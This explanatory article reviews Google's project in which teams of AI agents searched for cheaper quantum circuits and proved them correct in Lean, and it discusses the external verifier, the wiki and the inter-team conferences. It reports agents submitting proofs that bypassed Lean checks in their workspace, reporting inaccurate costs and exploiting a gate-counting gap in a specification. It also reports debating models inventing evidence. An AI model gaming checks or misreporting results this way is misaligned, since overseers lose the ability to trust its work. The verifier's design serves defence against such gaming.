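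### The external verifier

Agents can edit any file in their own workspace, so a successful check there proves little. An agent might weaken a theorem, add a convenient assumption, switch off part of Lean's checking or report the wrong cost. It could also keep a theorem's wording but change a definition the theorem uses. If the definition of the T count skipped every second T gate, the cost theorem would look the same but mean something else.

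The external verifier therefore runs where the agents cannot reach it. It rebuilds every submission in a clean, isolated sandbox and compares it with a frozen copy of the specification, using Lean's *Comparator*, a program for judging proofs from untrusted sources. Lean's reference manual calls this method the "gold standard" and recommends it for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards or proofs from unaligned AI.

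Comparator first builds the submission inside a sandbox, in case the files contain harmful code, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays every step of the proof and checks that the theorem is the one the researchers set. It can replay the proof with both Lean's own core and a separate checker called nanoda, so that a bug in one is less likely to let a false proof through. Comparator is fairly new, and less than a year before the Google paper came out, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) encouraged people to try it but described it as a beta version at best.

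A submission has to meet three conditions:

1. **The theorems and definitions are unchanged.** This applies to the statements of the target theorems and to every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly.
2. **The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Without this rule, an agent could simply add "my circuit is correct" as an axiom. The proof also cannot contain `sorry`.
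3. **The proved cost equals the claimed cost.** The cost theorem must reduce to the exact figure the agent reported. For the final photochemistry circuit, that figure is 605,980,010,227,389.

The verifier runs automatically before any solution enters the shared wiki, so a team can build on another team's circuit without reading its proof or trusting the agents that wrote it.

### Flawed results and gaps in specifications

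Shirobokov and colleagues describe two kinds of flawed result. One kind came from agents' mistakes or shortcuts. Agents submitted broken proofs, some of which had bypassed the Lean checks in their own workspace, and estimated costs with scripts that turned out to be inaccurate. The external verifier rejected the broken proofs, and agents from other teams challenged doubtful claims during the conferences. A wrong estimate could still waste a team's time, but it could not be accepted as a result.

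The others came from gaps in the specifications. In one case, agents exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates to get a lower score without improving the circuit. The verifier can't detect this, because the proof is valid and the theorem is the one the researchers wrote. Suppose, for example, that a specification gave a Toffoli gate less weight than the T gates needed to build it. An agent could then lower the circuit's score just by relabeling groups of gates as Toffolis. Researchers and agent teams closed the gaps they found by revising the specifications. The final photochemistry and P450 specifications require circuits to break every Toffoli gate down into Clifford and T gates, so Toffolis have no separate weight to exploit.

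The verifier applies the same test to every submission, so it catches any proof that breaks one of the three conditions. But a gap in a specification is found only if somebody notices that a result looks too good or that a circuit has not really changed, so fixing the known gaps does not rule out others.

### What a passed check leaves to human judgment

A reader has to trust that a theorem matches its intended meaning. *End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (2026) points out that the reader also has to trust Lean's core. Many people have examined the core, and every Lean project depends on it. A mismatch is a bigger concern because each specification is new.

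Zhang and colleagues give several examples of valid proofs that establish the wrong claim. A theorem might cover only the easiest inputs, or count any output as correct. A cost limit might depend on the circuit itself. For example, if a circuit has 1,000 CNOT gates and the intended limit is 100, defining the limit as "the number of CNOT gates in this circuit" turns the requirement into 1,000 ≤ 1,000, which is true but doesn't enforce the intended limit. Lean would accept all of these proofs, and only a person who knows what the theorem should mean could notice the error.

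The advantage is that a person has much less to read. Zhang and colleagues measured this for the nine algorithms in their library. Their attack on RSA-2048 encryption draws on about 193,000 lines of code. Someone who trusted none of the library would have to read about 2.3% of those lines, or roughly 4,400, to know what the final theorem means. Once experts have checked the shared definitions, that falls to 0.43%, or about 830 lines. These figures don't measure difficulty, and a line that sets a cost limit may need more thought than many others.

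In the Google project, the reader also has to trust the library's own definitions, such as what each gate does and how Lean counts it. A mistake there could affect all five problems. The physical inputs could also be wrong. The published photochemistry algorithm does not state the masses of the nuclei, so the researchers calculated them from standard atomic masses. Lean can prove that a circuit simulates the molecule with those masses, but not that the masses are right.

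A circuit can pass the check even if a better one exists, and even if nobody has a complete list of its gates. The photochemistry circuit needs 3,326,848 rotations whose angles come from a polynomial of very high degree. The proof shows that suitable angles exist and that Clifford and T gates can approximate the rotations closely enough at the stated cost. Nobody has calculated the angles yet, and the circuit can't be run without them. A reasonably efficient method for calculating them is known, and the published algorithm needs the same kind of calculation for an even larger polynomial.

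## How the agent teams divided the work

In the project, an agent team is one or more language-model agents that a single researcher configures and launches. The researcher chooses the language models, the prompts, the division of labor and the software framework that runs the agents. All teams working on the same problem share a specification, an external verifier and channels for exchanging results, but Shirobokov and colleagues set no rules for how a team works internally.

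All the large-scale runs used Gemini 4 Carbon, so the choice of model made little difference in practice. While exploring, agents could use any outside tool, including derivations in ordinary mathematical prose, simulations on ordinary computers, numerical optimization and remote computing clusters.

### Single agents and hierarchies

The simplest teams had a single agent that kept revising one candidate circuit. The most complex were hierarchies in which specialized agents designed subroutines, analyzed errors or wrote Lean proofs.

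The final photochemistry circuit shows how these jobs differ. It repeats its walk step about 3.3 million times, and each step uses 30,116 T gates:

| Part of the walk step | T gates |
|---|---|
| Copying the coordinates of two particles into ancillas, then clearing the copies | 25,102 |
| Calculating 1/r, where r is the distance between the particles | 3,060 |
| Setting the weights for nuclear charges and particle pairs | 1,256 |
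| Applying the kinetic energy | 446 |
| Reflection that completes the step | 252 |

An agent designing subroutines can work on one of these parts at a time, and copying coordinates looks like the place to start. Halving the number of T gates used for copying would remove 42% of the T gates in the step, while eliminating the kinetic energy part entirely would remove only 1.5%.

Error analysis has to cover the whole circuit because small errors in millions of steps can add up, and the final state may differ from the ideal by at most 0.01. If the walk steps were the only source of error and contributed equally, each could add no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Less precise operations often need fewer T gates, so an agent has to work out which parts of the circuit can be less precise. The agent writing the proof must then justify every gate and error limit in a form that Lean accepts. Shirobokov and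 colleagues do not report which agents did which of these jobs for this circuit.

Dividing the work has a drawback, because the parts of a circuit share qubits. In the final cytochrome P450 circuit, most walk steps borrow 11 qubits that phase estimation does not need yet, and each of these steps takes 27,402 T gates. During the last 127 steps, phase estimation is using all of its qubits, so each step has less workspace and takes 37,642 T gates, over a third more. An agent that worked on the walk step alone, without knowing when those 11 qubits were free, could not have counted its T gates correctly.

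Google found a similar problem in ordinary programming. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Antigravity* that, in earlier agent runs, parallel agents did worse on tightly connected code than successive rounds of writing and revising. Proved subroutines make it easier to divide a circuit, but agents still have to fit their ancillas into the shared workspace.

### From a proposal to a verified circuit

Each search began with a general instruction to lower the cost. Researchers put their knowledge of the problem into the specification and did not suggest circuit designs in the prompt. The team started from the baseline or the best verified circuit in the shared wiki, and an agent then proposed a change.

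One successful change in the fusion problem concerned the attraction between electrons and protons. The protons do not sit on the circuit's position grid, so the circuit shifts all 218 electrons to put a proton on a grid point, applies the attraction, and shifts them back. Each shift changes the phases of the amplitudes by an amount that depends on the electrons' total momentum, so the circuit has to calculate that total.

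Earlier circuits from the search computed and uncomputed the total for each shift, so they added up 218 momenta four times in every walk step. The improved circuit keeps the total in a 42-qubit register between walk steps and needs only two summations per step.

An agent can estimate the benefit of such a change before proving anything. The four summations took up about a fifth of the T gates in a walk step, so removing two cuts the T gates by about a tenth. The register adds 42 qubits to a circuit of about 4,300, an increase of about 1%. The spacetime volume is therefore about 0.90 × 1.01 = 0.91 times what it was, a 9% reduction. For less predictable changes, an agent can write a script that counts gates, or simulate a small version of the circuit.

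Writing the proof can reveal a mistake in the design. The protons and the alpha particle change the electrons' total momentum during part of each walk step. If an agent's first version left the old total in the register during that part, the agent could not prove that the register matched the true total, and Lean would report an error at that point in the proof.

The agent then has to find out whether the circuit is wrong or only its proof. Here the circuit would be wrong, so rewriting the proof would not help. The final circuit avoids the problem by clearing the register before the momentum changes and calculating the new total afterwards. Once Lean accepts both theorems, the team submits the circuit to the external verifier. If the circuit passes, agents can use it as the starting point for further changes.

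Shirobokov and colleagues describe the general instruction, the starting points, the use of numerical estimates, the revisions in response to errors from Lean, and the final check. They also report the momentum register and its 10% saving in T gates. The failed first version is a hypothetical example, because the paper includes no log of any team's attempts.

The paper also does not prescribe an order for the steps inside a team. In the arcsine search, for example, agents first tested circuits numerically and began using Lean only later. Not every successful change survives. The final version does not include a change from iteration 49 that reduced the resources needed for the fusion circuit.

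### Fixed roles and single search loops

Some other AI research systems fix the division of labor in advance. Shirobokov and colleagues give several examples, including the Virtual Lab, whose agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Another is Google's Co-Scientist, which Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes as a coalition of specialized agents that generate, evaluate and refine hypotheses in repeated rounds.

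A planned division of labor works well when the stages of a job are known beforehand. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, used a team of specialized agents to translate a known theorem of quantum physics and its proof into Lean. The agents were coordinated by a mathematical blueprint and periodic human review, but for some statements they found proofs that are not in the standard literature.

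*AutoformBot* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which thousands of agents translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean definitions, theorems and other declarations. The project's software scheduled tasks based on the dependencies between results.

Both projects started from mathematics that people had already written down. In a search for a better circuit, nobody knows in advance which subroutines the best design will need. For example, the final fusion circuit relies on a subroutine for particles at close range that has no counterpart in the baseline, so a team organized around the baseline's subroutines would have had no worker assigned to it.

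Other systems use a single search loop. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), software assembles a prompt, and two Gemini models write candidate programs. The faster model tries a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one provides more considered suggestions. Automated evaluators run and score the programs, and a database selects which ones to include in later prompts.

Google DeepMind tried this loop on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. But the loop depends on a program that the evaluators can run and score. The large quantum circuits are too big to run, and a half-finished proof does not show how close a circuit is to being correct. An agent with a choice of tools can work on a derivation, simulate one part of a circuit or return to the proof, without having to produce a complete candidate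 each time.

Shirobokov and colleagues also classify the system in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) as a single search loop. George Tsoukalas co-wrote the quantum paper too, as did three people who helped develop AlphaEvolve. The group therefore had direct experience with single search loops when it chose a looser arrangement for this project.

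### Variety and the problem of comparison

Different kinds of team may explore more of the possible designs than identical teams would. A single agent that works on the whole circuit might notice a saving that involves several subroutines, while a specialized worker can spend longer on one of them. Seven teams took part in the photochemistry search, and the final circuit combines techniques from three. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so seven identical teams might also have come up with different techniques.

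The variety among teams also makes it hard to tell what caused a good result. Teams could differ in their prompts, frameworks and structure all at once, and they could start from one another's circuits. A hierarchical team that set a record might have been better organized, or it might have had a better prompt, more computing power or a better starting circuit. To measure the effect of organization, researchers would have to keep everything else the same and repeat the search several times with each structure.

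In a more controlled comparison, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents without set roles did better when they could communicate through a shared directory (*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team that communicated matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents.

In another test, agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits. Four communicating agents produced a 1,957-byte program, while the best result from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes. However, Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

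The quantum project had a clear measure of progress, either spacetime cost or the number of query rounds. But Park and colleagues varied only how the agents communicated, not how they divided the work, so these results cannot show whether a hierarchy would have found better circuits than a single agent.

### What the paper does not report

Shirobokov and colleagues do not report the full text of the prompts, how many agents each team had, how long the searches ran or how much computing power the searches used. They give the total number of teams for only one problem, the photochemistry search, which had seven. Their charts number the iterations but do not show how long each one took. They also do not compare team designs, so a researcher repeating the work would not know how many agents to start with.

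The paper's description of the project's GitHub files does not mention prompts or the software that ran the agents. Other researchers can check the circuits, but they would have to design their own agent teams to repeat the search.

The missing details make it impossible to judge how efficient the searches were, though they do not weaken the proofs. Finding the 2.49-fold saving for cytochrome P450, for example, might have taken a modest or an enormous amount of computing. It is also unclear whether the searches ended because the agents stopped producing new ideas or because the researchers ended the runs.

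Google's programming environment, Antigravity, includes a general tool for running agent teams called Teamwork. Google (2026) described it in August as a framework for agents that "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days". Google released a post titled *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* on 13 November, four days before the date on the revised quantum paper. The post's introduction lists results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering.

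Teamwork resembles the quantum project in some ways. According to Cornelißen, its agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers, which can include Lean, test whether they work. Each agent receives only the files and tools it needs for its part of the task. But Shirobokov and colleagues left the choice of framework to each researcher and do not name Antigravity or any other, so the resemblance does not show that any quantum team used Teamwork. The post would not establish computing costs either, since Cornelißen notes that Google gave no token counts or prices for the software projects it described.

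## How teams shared results and ideas

Teams working on the same problem shared their work through the wiki and through conferences held every four hours. Shirobokov and colleagues credit their best circuits to collaboration between teams, and they estimate how much of the savings came through each channel.

### What the wiki contains

The wiki has a separate directory for each problem and keeps a record of every change. A directory contains:

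- **The best verified solution.** This is a complete circuit with its proofs. A new team can start from it instead of from the baseline.
- **Reusable Lean files.** These prove smaller results that other solutions can import, so a team does not have to prove them again.
- **Notes on ideas.** Each note covers a family of related ideas and labels it verified, promising or a dead end. Short technical lessons accompany the labels.

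A history file lists the successive record solutions and the teams that share the credit for each.

The external verifier checks the solutions and Lean files, but the notes are summaries that only go through a review, so their labels can be wrong. A wrong "dead end" label is harder to discover than a wrong "promising" one, because it discourages agents from trying the idea again.

A useful dead-end note gives a concrete obstacle, such as a numerical counterexample where the proposed method gives the wrong result, or a short Lean proof that the method cannot work. One note in the wiki proved why a certain shortcut fails, which stopped two proposals from other teams. Without the note, Lean would still have rejected any attempt to prove that the shortcut worked, but only after an agent had spent time on it.

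Teams could also make use of each other's unfinished work. One team proved a set of helper files, a second imported them, and a third reused them in its circuit for the fusion problem.

### When a new solution replaces the old one

To replace the wiki's best solution, a circuit must pass the external verifier and, by default, have a cost at least 5% lower than the current best. Shirobokov and colleagues set this minimum so that teams would not spend effort adapting to frequent small updates. After an update, a team that has built changes on the old circuit may have to fit them into the new one and repair the proofs.

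The minimum limits how often this can happen. The photochemistry search lowered the cost by a factor of 8.22, which allows at most 41 successive reductions of 5%. A 1% minimum would allow up to 209.

The drawback is that a small improvement may stay with the team that found it. Two changes that each save 3% would not qualify separately, but they would qualify together because their combined saving is 5.9%. A team can still describe small savings at a conference before it has enough of them to combine.

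If a problem already has an established solution, a new solution can also enter the wiki if its Lean code is at least 20% shorter and its cost is even slightly lower. Solutions tend to grow as teams add to them, and a very long file may not fit in the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Lean also takes longer to compile a long file, which slows down every later attempt.

Under the default rules, some hypothetical submissions would fare as follows:

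| Cost compared with the current best | Length of the Lean code | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 6% lower | longer | yes |
| 1% lower | 25% shorter | yes |
| 1% lower | 10% shorter | no |
| the same | 50% shorter | no |

The last row shows a disadvantage of requiring a lower cost. A rewrite that halved the code without changing the circuit would make every team's work easier but would not qualify.

### How the conferences work

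The conferences are open to the agents of all participating researchers, whatever software runs them. Agents ask questions, challenge one another's claims and suggest constructions for other teams to test. A team with a partial idea can therefore get help before it has anything to submit to the verifier.

The discussion rules encourage agents to reply directly to one another instead of posting separate status reports. Shirobokov and colleagues wanted to avoid the one-way broadcasting typical of unstructured agent message boards, citing a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that asks why a subroutine needs so many ancillas may get an answer from another team, whereas one that reports only that its circuit now uses 4% fewer resources gives other teams little they can use.

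A claim posted at a conference, like any estimate made during a search, does not count until a verified solution in the wiki supports it. This lets agents suggest risky ideas without making the record less reliable.

### A shared register in the fusion circuit

One exchange in the fusion search concerned a shared register, a block of ancilla qubits that different subroutines in a circuit can use in turn. The register has to be large enough for the subroutine that needs the most qubits. If three subroutines need 280, 250 and 200 qubits, cutting the first to 220 would reduce the register only to 250, because the second would still need that many. To shrink the register further, a team would have to reduce the second subroutine as well.

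Teams 2 and 3 shrank the register from 288 qubits to 231 over five successive records in the wiki, and Team 1 contributed through the conferences. Later records reduced it to 210.

Shirobokov and colleagues reproduce part of the agents' discussion between the first and second records. The excerpt spans two conference sessions, and each post replies directly to the one before it. The agents therefore resumed the thread in the second session, after having time to test what they had discussed.

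The smaller register saved 78 qubits, less than 2% of the final fusion circuit's 4,338. With the same number of T gates, the larger register would have raised the circuit's spacetime cost by less than 2%. The smaller register alone could not have met the default 5% minimum even once, so the five records must also have included other savings or much shorter code.

### How the photochemistry circuit changed hands

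Sharing had a much larger effect in the seven-team photochemistry search. Team 1 led after its initial run, and the lead then changed teams eight times.

The ancestry of the final circuit is better evidence of collaboration than changes of lead, since teams working separately would also overtake one another. Shirobokov and colleagues traced the circuit from the baseline through a series of verified circuits by Teams 1, 2 and 3, whose techniques it combines. Other teams also made improvements during the search, but later designs replaced them.

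The largest single improvement lowered the spacetime cost by 34%. It came from copying the coordinates of two interacting particles into ancillas instead of swapping the particles into fixed positions and back, as the baseline does. Team 1 proposed the idea at a conference, and Team 2 refined it and proved it worked. A similar exchange led to a way of calculating 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles, that uses fewer resources.

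In the first case, Team 2 could use Team 1's idea without waiting for Team 1 to produce a working circuit and a proof, because the teams shared unfinished ideas.

### How much came from other teams

To estimate how much each channel contributed, Shirobokov and colleagues looked at every verified gain in the three scientific simulations and classified it by where the new idea came from. They counted only the period in which both the wiki and the conferences were active. The averages for the three problems were:

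| Source of the new idea | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|
| The team's own search | 61% |
| Another team's wiki entry or Lean file | 15% |
| A conference | 24% |

These are shares of the logarithmic reduction. Successive savings multiply, so simple subtraction would give a misleading picture. If one change halves a cost from 100 to 50 and another halves it again to 25, the first removes 50 units and the second only 25, although both had the same proportional effect. Logarithms give them equal credit:

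**share of one gain = ln(cost before it / cost after it) / ln(cost at the start / cost at the end)**

The 34% drop in the photochemistry search accounts for about a fifth of the whole 8.22-fold cost reduction on a logarithmic scale. The drop multiplied the cost by 0.66, and ln(1/0.66) / ln(8.22) = 0.416/2.11 ≈ 0.20. Five drops of that size in a row would lower the cost about eightfold.

Measured by subtraction, the same drop would have accounted for 39% of the total saving if it had been the first change in the search, but only 7% if it had been the last.

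The contribution of other teams' ideas also varied widely between problems. These ideas supplied 13% of the reduction in the fusion problem and 63% in cytochrome P450. The average for all three problems is 39%, so the share for photochemistry must be about 41%.

A high share does not necessarily mean a large saving. If each share applied to the whole search, cross-team ideas would account for these factors:

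| Problem | Whole reduction | Cross-team share | Factor from cross-team ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion stopping power | 11.8× | 13% | 1.4× |
| Photochemistry | 8.22× | about 41% | 2.4× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 2.49× | 63% | 1.8× |

For P450, for example, the natural logarithm of the whole reduction is 0.91, and 63% of that is 0.57, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. These factors are upper limits for the period the researchers measured, because some of each reduction may have come before both channels were active. By this estimate, P450 had the highest cross-team share, but photochemistry may have gained more from sharing.

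### What the shares leave out

Classifying the gains required judgment because, as Shirobokov and colleagues note, one proof may combine a team's own ideas with others from the wiki and the conferences, which often makes the credit hard to separate. For the 34% drop, Team 1 had the idea, but Team 2 refined it and wrote the proof. Under the stated rule, the drop counts as a result of the conferences, and it makes up at least a fifth of the photochemistry reduction in the measured period. Moving this one gain to Team 2's own work would cut the cross-team share for photochemistry from about 41% to about 21% or less, and the average for the three problems from 39% to about 32%.

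The shares probably understate the wiki's value in other ways. When a team improved another team's circuit with an idea of its own, the gain counted as the team's own work, even though it might never have built the original circuit itself. The shares also omit the value of dead-end notes, which save time by stopping agents from trying something, because a circuit that nobody builds produces no gain to classify.

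The shares also don't show how much worse the circuits would have been without any exchange, because Shirobokov and colleagues report no run without the wiki and conferences. A team that took an idea from a conference might have found it alone a day later, or might never have found it. Their records do show that ideas moved between teams and ended up in the best circuits.

### Experiments with shared memory

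Researchers have made this comparison on other problems. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which Shirobokov and colleagues cite, reports tests of a system similar to the wiki. Its agents work in separate workspaces and share folders of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. They do not normally message one another directly. They can forget to read or update the folders, so the system regularly reminds them to write down what they have learned and to reconsider their approach when they are stuck.

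In one experiment, Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and saving tools. Its results got worse on all three tasks:

| Task | With notes and tools | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program run in fewer processor cycles (lower is better) | 1,350 | 1,601 |
| Packing irregular shapes (higher is better) | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| Scheduling transactions (higher is better) | 4,566 | 4,444 |

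This shows that written notes can help even an agent working alone. To test sharing, Qu and colleagues compared four agents with shared folders to the best of four agents working separately. The sharing agents did better on all three tasks. In the first, they got the program down to 1,103 cycles, while the best result before the study was 1,363.

Sharing appears to have helped in that task. In its logs, about 36% of attempts started from another agent's code, and these attempts produced 66% of the new records. Part of the difference may arise because agents borrow code when it is better than their own, so they start from stronger code. In the shape-packing task, agents borrowed code less often but referred to one another's notes and tools in 87% of rounds. They also created a folder called "what NEVER worked", much like the wiki's dead-end notes.

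Qu and colleagues found that notes made much less difference on easier tasks. Agents wrote few of them, and attempts that drew on stored knowledge succeeded only slightly more often than those that did not.

The quantum searches were long and difficult, so they are closer to the tasks on which notes helped most. Sharing may be even more valuable when results need proofs, because a team that imports a proved subroutine doesn't have to design it or prove it. But the CORAL experiments measured programs that a computer could run and score, and each participant was a single agent, not a team. They also had nothing like the conferences, which Shirobokov and colleagues estimate contributed more than the wiki.

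### Whether discussion helps agents

Research on debate between language models gives mixed results. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model in which agents choose among fixed answers and update their beliefs after hearing from others. It proves that, in this model, discussion does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. An agent that is 60% confident in that answer might be 70% or 50% confident after the next round, but the average remains 60%. Most of the benefit of using several agents then comes from majority voting.

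The result assumes symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears from. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with another in which debate can outperform a majority vote under different conditions.

Neither theory closely fits the conferences. Agents designing a circuit do not have a fixed list of answers to vote on, and the useful outcome of a discussion may be a design that nobody had considered. One team may also have a proof or counterexample that the others lack, which gives the other teams a reason to change their minds.

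Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the way agents discuss a problem also matters. They mainly tested whether pairs of language models could find mistakes in another model's answers. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so combining them had a lot of potential. Errors would have fallen by 18% to 77% if a pair had always chosen the right verdict whenever either model had it.

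Chen and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- **Competition.** Each model defended an assigned position and tried to persuade a judge, which was also a language model. Debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. In four of six pairings, the result was 14 to 45 points worse than that of the stronger model working alone, on a measure that puts most weight on catching errors.
- **Consensus.** The models tried to agree. They often repeated each other's arguments, and a stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one. On average, the result was slightly worse than that of the stronger model alone.
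- **Collaboration.** The models tried to supply missing evidence, check quotations and point out weaknesses in their own claims as well as the other model's. Only this method did better on average than the stronger model alone, and it kept its advantage when single models had the same computing budget.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why competition can fail. If the judge ignores the debate, a debater who cares only about winning has no reason to be informative, and if the debaters are uninformative, the judge has no reason to listen. Some earlier experiments found that competitive debate can work, but the incentive to win doesn't guarantee that it will.

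The Google conferences are closest to the collaborative method. The agents shared the goal of lowering the cost, and the rules encouraged them to answer one another's points. They did not need to persuade a judge or reach agreement, because Lean would reject a false result.

Lean can't catch the opposite mistake, where criticism at a conference persuades a team to drop a sound idea, because the team never writes a proof to check. The behavior Chen and colleagues saw in consensus debates suggests this could happen, especially if agents agree too readily. Shirobokov and colleagues do not report how often conference criticism was wrong, or whether any team later revived an idea that others had rejected.

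## Numerical tests and formal proof in the arcsin search

Shirobokov and colleagues used both tests and proofs for arcsine, the only one of the five problems in which agents could run complete candidate circuits on an ordinary computer. A test takes seconds, and a failure gives the agent a specific input to investigate. A proof in Lean takes much more work but covers every input.

### Why kickmix circuits are easy to test

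Kickmix is a restricted set of quantum operations whose circuits an ordinary computer can test quickly. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which describes an open contest to improve a circuit for attacking elliptic-curve encryption, lists three types of operation:

- **Reversible gates**, such as the bit flip, CNOT and Toffoli, which turn one string of bits into another.
- **Phase gates**, such as CZ, which leave the bits alone and change only the phase of the amplitude.
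- **Measurements that erase a temporary value**, such as an AND, followed by a phase correction that depends on the result.

If a kickmix circuit starts with a single string of bits, it still has a single string after each of these operations. A simulator therefore has to store only the measurement results, one phase and one bit for each qubit. For 100 qubits, the state takes 100 bits and a phase instead of 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes.

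Simulation time grows in proportion to the number of gates. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that simulates 60 billion operations a second on one processor core. The software ran a circuit of 86 million gates on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds.

In a real algorithm the input is usually a superposition of many strings, but quantum operations are linear, so the circuit acts on each string as if it were the only one. If the circuit produces the right bits and phase for every string, it also works for every superposition of them. The test has to check the phase because a wrong sign would leave the bits unchanged but spoil the interference later.

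A circuit might also erase a qubit without correcting the phase. The simulator picks each measurement result at random, so whenever the erased qubit was 1, the sign comes out wrong half the time. If the tests run such an input 64 times, the chance of missing the mistake is 1 in 2⁶⁴.

Kickmix allows operations that turn one string into a superposition of several only in the brief step that erases a value. This rules out general use of the Hadamard gate and therefore the quantum Fourier transform, which the new fusion circuit applies to all its electrons. Khattar and colleagues estimate that an ordinary computer can check circuits without such restrictions only up to roughly 40 qubits.

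### What a passed test guarantees

If a circuit has few enough possible inputs, a computer can test them all. Otherwise, it has to test a random sample. When a circuit fails on a fraction ε of its inputs, the chance that it passes N random tests is:

**(1 − ε)ᴺ**

A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing 10,240 tests. Passing 102,400 tests rules out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence.

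A low failure rate on single strings still allows a larger error on a superposition. Khattar and colleagues prove that if the failure rate is ε, the probability of any later measurement result can be off by at most 2√ε, provided the tests choose inputs with the same probabilities as the superposition in the real algorithm. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is about six percentage points. Reducing that limit to one percentage point would take about 3.5 million tests without a failure.

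An agent that knew the test inputs in advance could also design a circuit that worked only for them. To prevent this, the verifier that Khattar and colleagues describe generates the inputs from a secret value and a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the submitted circuit file. Changing a single byte of the file produces a new set of tests.

### The arcsine task

Many quantum algorithms use arcsine to turn a stored number into a rotation angle, for example when they load a probability distribution or solve a system of linear equations. In the project's version, the input y and the output each have 25 bits, with one for the sign, one for the whole-number part and 23 for the fraction. Adjacent numbers differ by 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The permitted error for any y from −1 to 1 is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than that difference.

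The circuit adds its approximation to the number b already in the output register, and the specification requires it to work for all 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and b.

If a kickmix circuit for this task had 10,000 operations, one processor core performing 60 billion operations a second could run it for all of the roughly 17 million permitted values of y in about three seconds, but running it for every combination of y and b would take about six years. Tests can therefore check the approximation's accuracy for every permitted y, but they can only sample the values of b. A proof covers every combination because it can rely on an adder working the same way whatever number is in the register.

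### How the cost fell

The agents first searched only among kickmix circuits and used tests to check them. The researchers then told them to continue from the best circuit they had found, using the Lean specification. At first the agents kept to operations that kickmix also allows, and later they used others:

| Stage | Qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost | Reduction from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
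| Published circuit | at least 245 | 440,576 | at least 107,941,120 | – |
| Kickmix search | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217× |
| Lean, with operations kickmix allows | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260× |
| Lean, with other operations | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292× |

The kickmix search accounts for about 95% of the 290-fold reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale, though it started from a published 2018 circuit that was relatively easy to beat. The work in Lean produced a further 26% reduction.

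The paper gives two accounts of the middle step. In the main text, the kickmix search reached 415,200. In the arcsine appendix, which has the more detailed history, the kickmix search reached 498,168, and agents got to 415,200 after they started using Lean. The main text may be classifying circuits by their operations, since the circuit with a cost of 415,200 could still be translated into kickmix.

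The difference affects how much of the improvement we can credit to Lean. If the appendix is right, agents cut the cost by 17% while writing proofs about circuits they could have tested instead. This doesn't show that the proofs helped, because the agents also had more time, and a longer kickmix search might have found the same improvements. The final 11% is better evidence for Lean, because it came from operations that kickmix doesn't allow.

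### How the circuit calculates arcsine

Arcsine is hard to approximate near 1 because its graph becomes so steep. Between the last two numbers on the 25-bit grid, y rises by one step and arcsin(y) rises by about 4,096 steps. A single polynomial would need a very high degree to follow that rise. The published circuit uses a cubic polynomial for values up to 0.5 and calculates a square root for larger ones.

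The agents' circuit uses a different quadratic formula on each of 440 short intervals, so it doesn't need to calculate a square root. It works as follows:

1. **Remove the sign.** Since arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y), the circuit only has to handle values from 0 to 1 and can restore the sign later.
2. **Split off the linear part.** The circuit treats arcsin(y) as y + r(y) and approximates only the remainder, r(y). For small values, the remainder is tiny. When y is 0.1, for example, r(y) is about 0.00017. The circuit needs only an adder to include the y.
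3. **Find the interval.** The width of each interval is roughly proportional to its distance from 1, so the intervals are narrowest where the graph is steepest. The circuit counts the leading zeros of 1 − y, which shows how close y is to 1, and shifts the bits to get the position t within the interval.
4. **Look up three coefficients.** The number of the interval, s, has nine bits and determines the coefficients A, B and C.
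5. **Calculate the remainder.** The circuit adds A + Bt + Ct² to the output register.
6. **Clean up.** It erases the coefficients by measurement, then reverses the shift and the sign change to restore y.

Finitely many intervals are enough because the closest number to 1 on the grid is 2⁻²³ away. The circuit handles 1 itself separately.

The kickmix version of the circuit fits all this into 50 ancillas by reusing them. It adds the 19 high bits of A to the output, then erases them to make room for calculating t². The nine-bit interval number needs only two extra ancillas, because six of its bits are already the top bits of t and another replaces a bit of y that the circuit can recalculate later. At the peak, the ancillas hold 19 bits of A, 24 bits of B and C, five working bits for the lookup, one bit of the interval number, and one bit moved out of the input register.

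### Using interference to look up the coefficients

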